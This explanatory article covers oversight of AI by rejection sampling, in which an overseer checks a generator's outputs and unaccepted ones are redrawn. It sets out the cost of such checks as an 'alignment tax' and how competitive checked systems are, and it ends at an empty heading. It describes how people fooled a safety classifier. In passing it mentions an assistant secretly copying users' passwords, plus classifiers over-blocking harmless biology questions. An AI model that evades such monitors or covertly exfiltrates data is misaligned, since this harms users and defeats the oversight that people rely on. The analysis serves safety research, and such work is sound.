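# Oversight by rejection sampling, competitiveness and the alignment tax

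## How oversight by rejection sampling works

Oversight by rejection sampling is a method for making an AI system safer without changing its underlying model. The model, called the generator, produces a candidate output, and a separate judge, called the overseer, examines it. The system releases the output only if the overseer accepts it. Otherwise, the system discards it and has the generator produce another. The overseer can be a person, a classifier (a model that sorts outputs into classes such as safe and unsafe), another large model, or a combination of these.

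The method is simple. The standard objection is that every discarded candidate uses time and computing power, which a developer who skips the check saves. How serious this objection is depends on the details of the procedure.

### Why one prompt has many answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word), given the text so far. Software samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A prompt x therefore determines a probability distribution over complete outputs y, usually written π(y | x), and each run of the model draws one output from it.

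Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, encountered an example of this in 2021. Its researchers had trained a model on fan fiction, and by accident nearly all the stories were about the teenage spy Alex Rider. When they gave the model a sentence in which a man asks the narrator's name, it continued with "Alex" about 70% of the time. An overseer who objected to "Alex" would not need to retrain the model, because a few more draws would very probably produce a different continuation.

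The method depends on this randomness. *Saffron-1* (2025) lists greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token, among the common ways of picking tokens. With greedy decoding, a second draw would repeat the first, so redrawing after a refusal would achieve nothing. Temperature sampling keeps the randomness, and the temperature setting controls how much the draws vary.

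### The loop, step by step

Redwood built a complete small version of the procedure, which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe in full. The task was to continue a story without injuring any of its characters. The loop ran as follows:

1. A prompt arrives, consisting of three sentences from a story.
2. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on fan fiction, draws a one-sentence continuation at temperature 0.9.
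3. The overseer, a classifier that learned from human labels, takes in the prompt and the continuation together and returns a score for how likely it is that someone gets hurt.
4. The system compares the score with a threshold, which for the final classifier stood at 0.18%.
5. If the score is under the threshold, the system releases the continuation and stops. If not, it discards the continuation and goes back to step 2.
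6. After 100 refusals the system outputs nothing.

The 0.18% is a point on the classifier's scale, not a true probability of injury. Redwood Research described an early version's scores as extremely uncalibrated.

Step 6 limits the number of draws and returns nothing if none passes. Without a limit, the loop could run forever on a prompt for which no draw passes. Returning nothing ensures that no refused output reaches a user. A designer could also hand the case to a person, or to a weaker model that people already trust. Releasing the refused draw that scored best would always yield an answer, but it would give users output the overseer had rejected, on exactly the prompts where the check was most needed.

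The name comes from computational statistics, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A statistician who cannot draw directly from a complicated distribution draws from a simpler one and keeps only the draws that pass a test. In oversight, the simpler distribution is the generator's own, and the target is that same distribution restricted to outputs the overseer accepts. If the loop may run as long as it needs to, the probability of releasing output y is

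q(y | x) = π(y | x) / a(x) if the overseer accepts y, and 0 if it does not.

Here a(x) is the acceptance rate, the probability that the overseer accepts a single draw for the prompt x. Suppose the generator produces answer A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, and the overseer rejects only C. The acceptance rate is then 0.4, and the filtered system produces A 75% of the time and B 25%. A is three times as likely as B both before and after filtering.

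The filter removes some outputs without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) proves a version of this for single tokens. Of all the distributions that never produce a forbidden token, the closest to the original is the one made by removing the forbidden tokens and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Closeness here is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The same reasoning applies to whole outputs.

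### Four procedures that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "rejection sampling" for several methods with different overhead and guarantees. Below, it means the loop described above, redrawing until the overseer accepts an output and then using only that output.

Best-of-n draws a fixed number n of outputs and uses the one that the overseer scores highest. It has no threshold, so it always returns an output, even when all n are bad. Some of the confusion between best-of-n and rejection sampling goes back to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, which listed its method as "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)". The researchers drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scored highest. People preferred the best of 64 answers to an ordinary answer from the same model 68%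 of the time.

A threshold treats all accepted outputs alike, while best-of-n favours the highest-scoring outputs more strongly as n grows. According to *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), raising n against an imperfect scorer can end up selecting high-scoring answers that are actually worse. Redwood Research considered combining the two methods by drawing continuations in batches of ten until at least one in a batch passed, then using the safest of that batch. It left open whether the difference from taking the first accepted draw mattered.

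Many deployed products use a filter that refuses without redrawing. *RISA* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses under a safety taxonomy. When such a filter fires, the user typically gets a fixed refusal; *SafeSpec* (2026) treats this as the standard practice and proposes drawing several new candidates instead. The AI company Anthropic offers an intermediate option, described on its documentation page *Refusals and fallback*. When a classifier declines a request to one Claude model, the developer can have the same request retried on a different one. Later requests in that conversation can then go straight to the substitute, to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably decline again. That expectation makes sense where the classifier is reacting to the request. An overseer that judges only the prompt gives every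 draw the same verdict, so rejection sampling can help only when the overseer judges the output.

The remaining use of the term concerns training data. Here developers draw many outputs, keep the good ones and fine-tune a model on them, and this is the sense that Lambert gives to "rejection sampling". Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call it a standard method for training language-model agents. In a recent example, *Marathoner* (2026), a large model attempted computer tasks, and the developers kept an attempt only if its result passed every automated test. They trained a smaller model on the 40,820 attempts that survived. The checking in this procedure happens before deployment. Nothing in it obliges anyone to check what the trained model later produces, so it gives no assurance about any particular output. (Training on accepted outputs is also the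 main proposal for making oversight cheaper, a separate subject.)

| Procedure | Number of draws per answer | If every draw is bad | Check on the output in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Varies, up to a limit | No output, if the overseer catches them all | Yes |
| Best-of-n | Always n | Releases the highest-scoring one | Ranked only |
| Filter without redrawing | One | Refusal, if the filter catches it | Yes |
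| Rejection sampling for training data | Many, before deployment | Drops the example | None required |

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

No overseer is perfect. An overseer may refuse an acceptable output (a false rejection) or let through an unacceptable one (a missed failure). The threshold sets the balance between these errors.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are acceptable and 50 are not. The overseer gives each output a risk score between 0% and 100%, and the system rejects every output that scores at or above a threshold.

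| | Lenient threshold (50%) | Strict threshold (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outputs accepted | 931 | 760 |
| False rejections | 19 | 190 |
| Unacceptable outputs refused | 40 | 49 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 1 |
| Acceptance rate | 94.1% | 76.1% |
| Failures among accepted outputs | 10 in 941 | 1 in 761 |

Moving to the strict threshold catches nine more failures, at the price of 171 more false rejections. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a failure does. For a clumsy sentence in a story it would be absurd, and for instructions that help someone make a weapon it would be cheap. (On some scales a high score means safe, as it does for Einbinder and colleagues, and then raising the threshold makes the filter stricter.)

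Einbinder and colleagues also derive a ceiling on false rejections for their filter, which works token by token. It scores each unfinished output by the probability V that the finished output will be safe, and forbids any token that would bring V below a threshold c. If a share p of the generator's outputs to a prompt are safe, then at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

of those safe outputs would have run into the filter. For a prompt with p = 0.9, a threshold of 0.2 puts the ceiling at 2.8%, and a threshold of 0.5 puts it at 11%. The proof assumes that V is exact. A real system has to estimate it, which can break the guarantee, so the researchers tune the threshold on a held-out set of safe outputs instead.

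In the story experiment, Ziegler and colleagues chose a very strict setting. On ordinary prompts, their final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Rejection sampling can tolerate a much higher false rejection rate than a filter that doesn't redraw. When such a filter rejects a harmless answer, the user gets nothing, whereas rejection sampling draws again and usually gives the user another acceptable answer slightly later.

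Anthropic's experience with a plain filter shows how false rejections affect users. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the model's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Understanding AI, in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the downgrade. Anthropic had knowingly accepted such cases as a safety margin against misuse. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update had cut biology-related downgrades by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic achieved this by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, not only by moving a threshold. A more discerning overseer can reduce false rejections while letting through fewer failures than a looser threshold would.

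Redrawing also becomes less reliable when few draws are acceptable, a weakness the table of 1,000 outputs does not show. Suppose a prompt pushes the generator so hard towards harm that only 1 draw in 100 is acceptable, and the overseer makes errors at the same rates as in the strict column. Of 10,000 draws, the overseer accepts 198 of the 9,900 unacceptable ones and 80 of the 100 acceptable ones, so about 71% of the outputs it accepts on that prompt are unacceptable. Redwood Research pointed out in 2021 that if a classifier rejects 99 continuations in a row and then passes the hundredth, there is some reason to suspect a mistake. It suggested making the overseer stricter as rejections accumulate.

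### What attracts safety researchers

Oversight by rejection sampling is appealing partly because it leaves the generator unchanged. Developers usually make a model safer by fine-tuning it, but Einbinder and colleagues note that this training is costly, can reduce the model's general abilities, and must be repeated whenever the objective or the underlying model changes. An overseer is separate from the generator, so developers can improve or replace the overseer on its own.

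The larger attraction is that every output in use has passed a check, although the check is only as reliable as the overseer. Training improves a model's behaviour on average, which may not be enough where a single failure could be catastrophic. Ziegler and colleagues had such settings in mind when they trained a classifier to reject continuations that contained an injury. About 2.4% of their generator's unfiltered continuations contained one, and they estimated that the final classifier reduced this to roughly 2 in 100,000. That estimate rests on two missed examples and could easily be off by a factor of two or more. It also applies only to ordinary prompts. Contractors who tried to fool the same classifier, using a tool that suggested word substitutions, needed 26 minutes on average to write an injury that it missed.

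Here, an aligned system does what the people responsible for it intend, within limits they would endorse if they understood what it was doing. An unaligned system is one for which nobody has ensured this. It need not be hostile, and judging by the 2.4% figure, most of what it produces may be harmless and useful. Redwood Research also distinguished a system that does something bad intentionally from one that does it by accident, without understanding the result. Its project aimed at the intentional kind, and its researchers did not count a missed injury against the classifier when the generator had not understood it either.

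A generator running behind a sufficiently good overseer can count as part of an aligned system, while the same generator running without one is the unaligned alternative. The overseer makes the system safer but also more expensive to run. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a developer might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in deployment. Even with an automated overseer, Redwood Research worried that running a generator and a classifier repeatedly for each answer might not be competitive. Competitiveness therefore depends on how much more an accepted output costs than an unchecked one, and whether a developer with rivals would pay the difference.

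## What "competitive" and "alignment tax" mean

A safer AI system does little good if nearly everyone uses a less safe one instead. Researchers who propose a safety measure therefore usually ask whether the resulting system would be competitive, and how large an "alignment tax" the measure would impose on its developer. Both terms describe a comparison between two systems, so neither means much unless both systems are specified.

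An aligned system is competitive for a given use if it is close enough in cost and ability to its unaligned rival that people choose it for that use. The rival is the system a developer could build or run with the same resources without the safety measure. For oversight by rejection sampling, the rival is normally the same generator without the overseer.

The rival can be a system that nobody sells but that the developer, or another firm with a similar model, could offer. The phrase "with the same resources" rules out losses caused by unequal resources. For example, a small company that sells a checked chatbot might lose its customers to a much larger company's unchecked one. If it would have lost them without the check too, the check did not cause the loss.

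Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that safety alone is not enough. A project that builds nothing runs no direct risk of causing a catastrophe, but it also doesn't change what would have happened without it. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says this "do nothing" proposal is as unacceptable as an unsafe one.

### Training and performance competitiveness

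Hubinger found the idea of competitiveness murky and split it in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead could carry out the training procedure without losing that lead entirely. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product would serve the purposes people have for advanced AI, such as filling the economic roles they want it to.

The training test allows for some extra training time, and how much depends on the team's lead. A team two years ahead of its rivals can spend an extra eighteen months on training and still finish first, but the same delay would put a team with a two-month lead behind.

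A system can fail the training test but pass the other. Hubinger's first proposal uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards. The environment would reward honesty, cooperation and a willingness to accept correction. It could be very expensive to run, especially if it involved the real world, because the agent has to gather its own data by acting and learns little from each piece. The features needed to teach honesty might also make the environment even harder to simulate. If the environment also rewarded every skill that buyers want, the finished agent would do whatever they asked, but its makers might have lost their lead while training it.

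Imitative amplification, another of the proposals, could fail in the opposite way. A person answers questions with a model's help, and the developers train the model to imitate those assisted answers. The person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. With unlimited training, the model would answer like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger thinks imitating human language would probably be efficient enough for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. If people mainly want cognitive work, the method passes the training test. But some hard problems may need flashes of insight. If a tree of people who each handle a small piece cannot reproduce these, the model will not solve those problems and will fail the performance test.

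Hubinger adds that reinforcement learning can still be competitive, even though training a language model is cheaper, if reinforcement learning can produce powerful systems and language modelling cannot. More generally, a cheaper method makes another uncompetitive only if it can also produce powerful systems.

Neither of Hubinger's tests clearly covers running costs, which redrawing raises directly. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats cost separately. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready before competing systems or not much later. All three are matters of degree. After a brief search of an online forum for alignment research, Kokotajlo concluded that people who called AI systems "competitive" usually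 meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both.

Under this scheme, the main problem with oversight by rejection sampling is cost. It uses the same generator that the rival would use, so only building the overseer could cause delay. It can also hurt performance if the overseer rejects outputs that people would have valued.

### Competitive for what?

Kokotajlo described three possible futures to show how much depends on the kind of contest, though he warned that he did not think they were the most likely. In the first, a single AI system reaches a point where its abilities rise and its costs fall so fast that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. Being early then matters so much that a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.

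In the second, billions of AI agents come to dominate the world economy over several decades, and the designs with the best combination of performance and cost spread. In the third, a few powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade. The faction with the cleverest strategy wins, so each wants the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares much less about their price.

The same safety measure can do well in one of these futures and badly in another. Kokotajlo's example is impact regularisation, which means modifying an AI system to avoid having large effects on the world. He suspected that it would work well enough in the slowly changing economy but would be nearly useless to a world leader, who wants an adviser in order to have large effects. He called such judgements "hot takes".

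Similar reasoning applies to an overseer. Suppose that checking and redrawing made a system ten times as expensive to run without making its answers worse. Hardly anyone would run it in an economy of billions of agents competing on price, but the extra expense would matter little to a government that wanted the best strategic advice. Ordinary uses today differ in the same way. If a checked answer costs ten cents and an unchecked one costs one cent, a company that sorts a billion e-mails a year pays an extra $90 million, while a doctor who wants a second opinion on a difficult case pays an extra nine cents. The system would be uncompetitive for the company but not for the doctor, so anyone who calls it "uncompetitive" needs to say for which use.

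### The origin of the alignment tax

The idea behind the alignment tax began as a claim about time. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that aligning an advanced AI would foreseeably add development time because it involves extra code, extra testing and giving up some of the fastest ways of doing things. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities.) He imagined two projects with access to the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can, but takes enough care to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned system. The other cuts every possible corner. He claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less.

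The second half of that formula caps the minimum delay for long projects. The minimum grows in proportion to the length of the careless project until that project takes four years, and then stays at two years. The careful project therefore needs at least one extra year if the careless one takes two years, and at least two extra years, or 20%, if it takes ten.

Yudkowsky supported the claim mostly with analogies from engineering. He argued that most of the cost of a rocket goes into preventing it from exploding, and that NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. These examples make it plausible that high reliability is expensive, but they don't provide a figure for AI. He offered the 50% as a reasonable working premise and had not measured it. One of his more specific reasons was that human oversight limits how fast the whole system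 can go if every major decision has to pass through a person.

The phrase *alignment tax* came later. Its first known use, according to Wiktionary, was in a talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent or intelligent. The tax is the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also credits Yudkowsky with the idea, and credits Christiano with making the term popular.

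The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. This cost can take almost any form, including money, working time, computing power or lost ability. Some papers use the term for other trade-offs. In *Value Alignment Tax*, for example, Chen and Shen (2026) measure how training a model towards one value, such as security, shifts the other values it expresses.

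The alignment tax applies to only part of the work of making AI behave well. Christiano's overview slide in *AI alignment landscape* (2019) divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. In this sense, an AI is aligned if it tries to do what people want, and competent if it succeeds. The researcher Rohin Shah remarked in a comment on the piece that the slide applies the tax to alignment and not to competence.

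The distinction matters for an overseer because its refusals usually mix the two. For example, a coding assistant's overseer might reject programs that fail to run and also programs that secretly copy the user's passwords. The developer of an unaligned rival would also check that programs run, in order to keep customers, so only the search for hidden misbehaviour adds to the tax. Comparing a fully checked system with one that has no checks would overstate the tax.

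### No tax and total tax

The tax has two limiting cases. With no tax, the aligned system costs no more than the unaligned one, is as quick to build and is as capable, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a total tax, aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness, or nobody knows how to build an aligned version, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Some developers have reported that safety training raised a model's scores on some tasks, which would make the tax negative for those tasks.

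Writers sometimes call the second case a tax of 100%, which invites confusion, because others use 100% for something much milder. If aligning a system doubles its running cost, the extra cost is 100% of what the rival costs. That might be perfectly affordable. In what follows, a percentage always means extra cost as a share of the rival's cost:

tax = (cost of aligned system − cost of rival) / cost of rival.

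The alignment tax has no upper limit when it is measured as extra cost, as a percentage of what the unaligned system costs. An aligned system that costs eleven times as much as its unaligned rival has a tax of 1,000%. The tax is total when no amount of money could produce the aligned system, and it then can't be expressed as a percentage.

### Performance, development and time to deployment

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. A pretrained model has learned from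 large amounts of text but has had no alignment training.

Researchers have usually measured the performance tax as a drop in benchmark scores. Leike preferred a measure that converts more easily into money. Suppose an unaligned model reaches performance Z on some task and the aligned model scores lower. If the aligned model can reach Z by using T% more computing power each time it answers, the performance tax is T%. A system that always has to draw two answers and use the better one therefore has a performance tax of 100%.

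He miscalculated the tax in his next example, in which a system needs the best of four answers on 10% of its tasks. He put the tax at 4 × 10% = 40%, but the unaligned model would also have drawn one answer for each of those tasks, so only three of the four draws are extra. The average number of draws per task is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so the tax by his own definition is 30%. Both figures count only the draws and leave out the work of judging the answers.

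Leike's rough guess was that the development tax for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, was about 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3 itself. The alignment work took about nine months. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could do it for a new model in about three, because it could reuse much of the data and code. He warned against expecting this improvement to continue, because the existing methods will stop working once models can do tasks that humans struggle to evaluate, and developers will then need AI systems to help with the evaluation.

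The three taxes can't be sensibly added together. Suppose a model has a performance tax of 10%, a development tax of 15% and a delay of three months. Even the two percentages can't be added, because the first is a share of the cost of answering and the second is a share of the cost of building the model.

Converting everything into money helps only if the developer knows how much people will use the system. If a company spends $10 million building an overseer, that comes to a dollar per answer over ten million answers, but a tenth of a cent over ten billion. A performance tax, by contrast, recurs with every answer. The cost of a delay depends on what customers would have paid in those months and whether a rival reached them first.

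Adding the taxes together can also count the same work twice. Nine months of work by an alignment team appears in the development tax as salaries and in the time-to-deployment tax as nine months. Developers can also trade one tax for another. A company that spends an extra six months improving its overseer increases both of these taxes, but the better overseer may reject fewer good answers after deployment.

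Leike also pointed out that alignment taxes discourage developers even without competition. A weaker model is worth less to customers, high development costs put off investors, and each day of delay loses revenue from people who would have paid for the unaligned model. With competition, developers also risk losing customers to rivals. Leike thought a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive for language models that businesses rent through an API, because those businesses can easily switch suppliers.

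Leike's market evidence is suggestive at best. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that also hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer, and more people adopted them. As he acknowledged, the products differed in several other ways, so the comparison cannot show how many users the safety measures drove away.

### Fixed costs, proportional costs and ceilings

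A tax measured on today's systems says little about tomorrow's unless one knows how it grows. Some costs stay the same whatever the size of the system. Leike thought that most of InstructGPT's alignment cost was of this type, and that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. If so, then for a model ten times as expensive as GPT-3 his 5–20% would shrink to 0.5–2%. (He added that developers of larger models in fact tend to spend more on alignment, because more is at stake.)

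Other costs grow in proportion to the cost of running the system. If a developer has to draw every answer twice, the second draw costs as much as the first, so the tax stays at 100% whatever the model's size.

A different problem is a ceiling on ability, where the aligned system matches its rival only up to some level of difficulty, however much the developer spends. Leike's conversion of lost performance into computing power does not work beyond that level, because no value of T brings the system back to Z. A tree of human consultants that cannot reproduce a flash of insight would have such a ceiling, as would an overseer that cannot recognise a good answer to a problem it does not understand.

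Christiano frames the theoretical question as whether the overhead of alignment is linear or sublinear. Let C be the resources the unaligned rival requires and h(C) the extra resources needed to align it. The overhead is linear if h(C) grows in proportion to C, so the tax h(C)/C settles at a constant rate. It is sublinear if h(C)/C shrinks towards zero as C grows. Both a fixed overhead and one that grows with the square root of C are sublinear. In the square-root case, when C grows a hundredfold, the overhead grows tenfold and the tax falls to a tenth of its former rate.

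Christiano guessed that the overhead is sublinear. He had seen no strong argument for the linear view, but he thought both positions quite plausible and knew of obstacles to his approach that might lead to a proof of linear overhead. He was also asking about one particular danger, a failed system that ends up controlling a significant share of all resources. He took it to be obvious that safety in the everyday sense requires some overhead.

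The size of the overhead matters as much as how it grows with the system. Christiano noted that the extra running cost might be 1,000% or 0.1%, and a linear overhead of 0.1% would be negligible. A sublinear overhead that starts out large can still be prohibitive for current systems. The overhead could also grow faster than the system does, for instance if checking more capable models required disproportionately more scrutiny.

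A reader raised the question of ceilings with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who had written about alignment techniques that might not be competitive. The reader asked whether he considered even a 1% tax a failure, or worried that the techniques would reach a limit beyond which the tax becomes total. The reader suspected the second, and found the post clearer with "competitive" replaced by a term such as "arbitrarily capable", or "sufficiently capable" if the aim was only to build AI systems that could take over alignment research. The reader had long given up on a tax of zero, partly because keeping humans in the loop is slower and more expensive than leaving them out.

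These are very different standards. A system with a tax of exactly zero is competitive for every use, but few uses require that. A system whose ability levels off below what a task requires is useless for that task at any price, and a system that can do the task may still cost too much. The definition used here, close enough in cost and ability that people choose it, lies between the two readings. It requires that the system can do the job at a price people will pay.

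An invented example shows how much the types of tax can differ. A developer is considering three safety measures for three systems of increasing size. The first measure costs $20 million a year, whichever system it protects. The second adds 30% to the cost of running the system. The third costs nothing, but the system it protects cannot complete any task that would take a skilled person more than a week.

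| Rival's yearly cost | Longest task the rival completes | Fixed cost of $20 million | Surcharge of 30% | Ceiling at one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | One hour | Tax of 200% | $3 million, tax of 30% | No loss |
| $100 million | One week | Tax of 20% | $30 million, tax of 30% | No loss |
| $10 billion | One year | Tax of 0.2% | $3 billion, tax of 30% | Cannot do the longer tasks |

For the small system, the ceiling is the best choice and the fixed cost is by far the worst. The fixed cost becomes cheaper than the surcharge once the rival costs more than about $67 million a year. For the largest system, the fixed cost is hardly noticeable, while the ceiling rules out most of what makes the system worth $10 billion. A developer who tested all three measures on the small system and kept the cheapest would therefore have chosen the ceiling, which fails on the largest system.

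Oversight by rejection sampling has elements of all three. Designing the overseer is largely a fixed cost. Each redraw runs the generator again, so the cost of redrawing rises with the generator's own cost, though the rate will change if a better generator produces acceptable answers more or less often. Whether there is also a ceiling depends on what the overseer can judge.

### A system that only does alignment research

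A laboratory could use an AI system only to work on the alignment of later systems, without ever offering it to customers. It is not obvious what "competitive" means for such a system.

Leike argued that such a system could have a much higher performance tax, because alignment research is not a competition and researchers should share their progress freely. Suppose that each new generation of AI needs some alignment research, and that without a tax the computing power for this research would cost 1% as much as developing the new generation. A tax of 1,000% would raise this to 11% of the development cost. A laboratory might well accept the extra 10%, even though few customers would buy a product at eleven times its rival's price.

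Leike also considered a one-off effort to find an alignment method that works for AI systems of any ability. Its success would depend only on whether humanity could raise enough money to cover the total cost before it was too late. The tax would increase spending but probably not prevent success, unless the cost without the tax was already close to the most humanity could raise. He concluded that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. The numbers would have to be favourable for a hundredfold tax, since research that would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the new system would then cost as much as developing it.

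His reasoning about successive generations also requires that the performance tax not rise from one to the next. Each taxed system does the research that aligns its successor, so if each generation loses more performance than the last, the losses compound and the 11% figure no longer holds.

A research system also still has to be ready in time. Leike wrote that if alignment research falls behind AI capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he considered a very difficult coordination problem. In Kokotajlo's terms, cost competitiveness mostly stops mattering, but date competitiveness still matters. A laboratory may tolerate a check that makes each answer ten times as expensive, but it might not tolerate one that makes the research take ten times as long. Sampling many candidates can add expense without adding as much delay, because the laboratory can generate them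 at once on separate machines, but it cannot speed up a human overseer in the same way.

Competitiveness is still a meaningful concept here if we specify what the system is used for. The laboratory, rather than a customer, chooses between the systems, and the unaligned competitor is the same research model with nobody checking its work. The unchecked model is cheaper to run, but a laboratory has little use for alignment research it cannot trust. The research also competes with products for the laboratory's computers, and a laboratory with close rivals may be reluctant to accept the 11%.

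### A rival whose failures cost its owner money

An unaligned system may be cheaper, but some of its failures also harm its owner. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* cites YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon as companies that probably wish they had taken more precautions with their AI systems, if only to avoid the bad publicity. The essay adds that before a launch, developers are more conscious that a faster rival might get there first and that the precautions might turn out to be unnecessary.

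One can write this down. Let c be the cost of an unchecked answer and t the tax, so that the check adds tc to each answer. Let p be the share of unchecked answers that fail, p′ the share that fail despite the check, and L the loss to the owner from each failure. The check pays for itself if

tc < (p − p′) × L.

In the story-writing experiment, the overseer cut the failure rate from about 2.4% to almost zero. If each injury cost the owner a dollar in refunds and complaints, the owner would gain from any check that added less than about 2.4 cents to an answer. Below that price, even an owner with no interest in safety would install the overseer to save money. The gross tax is what the check costs. The net tax is that cost minus the cost of the failures it prevents, which in this case would be negative. Competitiveness depends on the net tax, since that is what an informed owner would compare.

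This argument works best for failures that are frequent and easy to trace to the product. L includes only what the owner loses, and much of the harm from an AI system may fall on other people. The gap between the owner's loss and the total harm is widest for catastrophes. Suppose a failure happens once in a trillion answers and does $1 trillion of damage. On average it costs the world a dollar per answer. But a company worth $10 billion cannot lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is at most one cent per answer. If a check that prevents the failure costs two cents per answer, it is worth fifty times its price to the world, but the company saves money by leaving it out. The company may also doubt the one-in-a-trillion estimate, because it will probably never have seen such a failure.

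## The argument that rejection sampling costs too much

Put loosely, the standard objection to oversight by rejection sampling is that the developer pays for answers nobody uses, and pays again to have every answer examined. Set out as numbered premises, the objection runs:

1. The unaligned rival pays for one draw per answer.
2. The overseen system has to check every output, because one missed failure may be catastrophic.
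3. Checking an output costs as much as drawing it, or more.
4. The overseer rejects many draws, and every rejection means another draw and another check.
5. Users and developers choose the cheaper system.

Therefore, people will not use the overseen system.

This argument is a reconstruction, since researchers have mostly made parts of it in passing. The closest published remark is from Redwood Research, which wrote in 2021 that repeatedly running a generator and a classifier to get safe continuations from its story filter seemed "potentially performance-uncompetitive". ("Performance" here includes running costs, which Kokotajlo would count under cost.) Redwood did not say how large the cost was, or how large it would have to be to matter.

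Ziegler, who led the project, gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcast host Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said that even a good way to judge an AI system's outputs may be very expensive, because it may involve running the system many times or consulting many people, so developers probably can't use it all the time in deployment. Yet he said an intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions. He added that if safety makes a system less capable, developers have a strong incentive to cut corners. These remarks cover premises 2, 3 and 5. Ziegler concluded that developers need to train systems that behave well almost every time without constant checking.

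Christiano (2017) raised the worry about competition earlier, in *Scalable AI control*. He set the goal of building an aligned version of whatever AI systems actually work. Each aligned version should be nearly as efficient as the original and stay so as the underlying technology improves. Otherwise, he warned, there would be an incentive to "skimp" on alignment.

### The cost of an accepted output

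An early formula, in *Look Before You Leap* (2021), measures the burden of oversight only by the overseer's time, calculated as the time per label multiplied by the number of labels. In the study, a person watched simulated agents learn to move around and labelled the moves that hit an obstacle. Each label took about 0.1 seconds because collisions are easy to spot, and the oversight lasted three to five hours depending on the task.

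Rejection sampling also has to pay for the draws. Let g be the cost of drawing an output, o the cost of checking it, and a the acceptance rate. Each attempt costs g + o, whether or not the overseer accepts the result. Let N be the average number of attempts. The system always makes one, and with probability 1 − a it fails and has to start again, so

N = 1 + (1 − a)N, which gives N = 1/a.

The expected cost of an accepted output is therefore

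(g + o) / a.

If the rival pays g for its single draw, the alignment tax is

tax = (1 + o/g)/a − 1.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time and assumes that each draw has the same chance of acceptance. It still holds if the system stops after a fixed number of rejected draws, because the system then makes fewer draws on average but also produces proportionally fewer accepted outputs. The formula leaves out the cost of building the overseer.

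Three invented cases show how widely the tax can vary. In each, a draw costs one cent.

| | Cheap classifier | Overseer as costly as the generator | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | 0.01 cents | 1 cent | $5 |
| Acceptance rate | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of an accepted output | 1.02 cents | 4 cents | $10.02 |
| Tax | About 2% | 300% | About 100,000% |

With the cheap classifier, about half of the 2% pays for checking and half for redrawing.

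If the overseer costs as much to run as the generator and rejects half the draws, the alignment tax is 300%. The tax would be 100% if the overseer accepted every draw, or if it rejected half of them but cost nothing to run. The combined tax is more than the sum of these because the overseer also has to check the draws it rejects.

With human review, an accepted output costs about 1,000 times what the rival pays. The $5 charge for a review would buy ten minutes from a reviewer who earns $30 an hour. The discarded draws add only about a cent per accepted output, and the system would cost 501 times as much as its rival even if the reviewer accepted everything. The ratio rises as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of a draw fell to a tenth of a cent and the reviewer still charged $5, the overseen system would cost about 10,000 times as much as its rival.

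### Cheap checks and expensive ones

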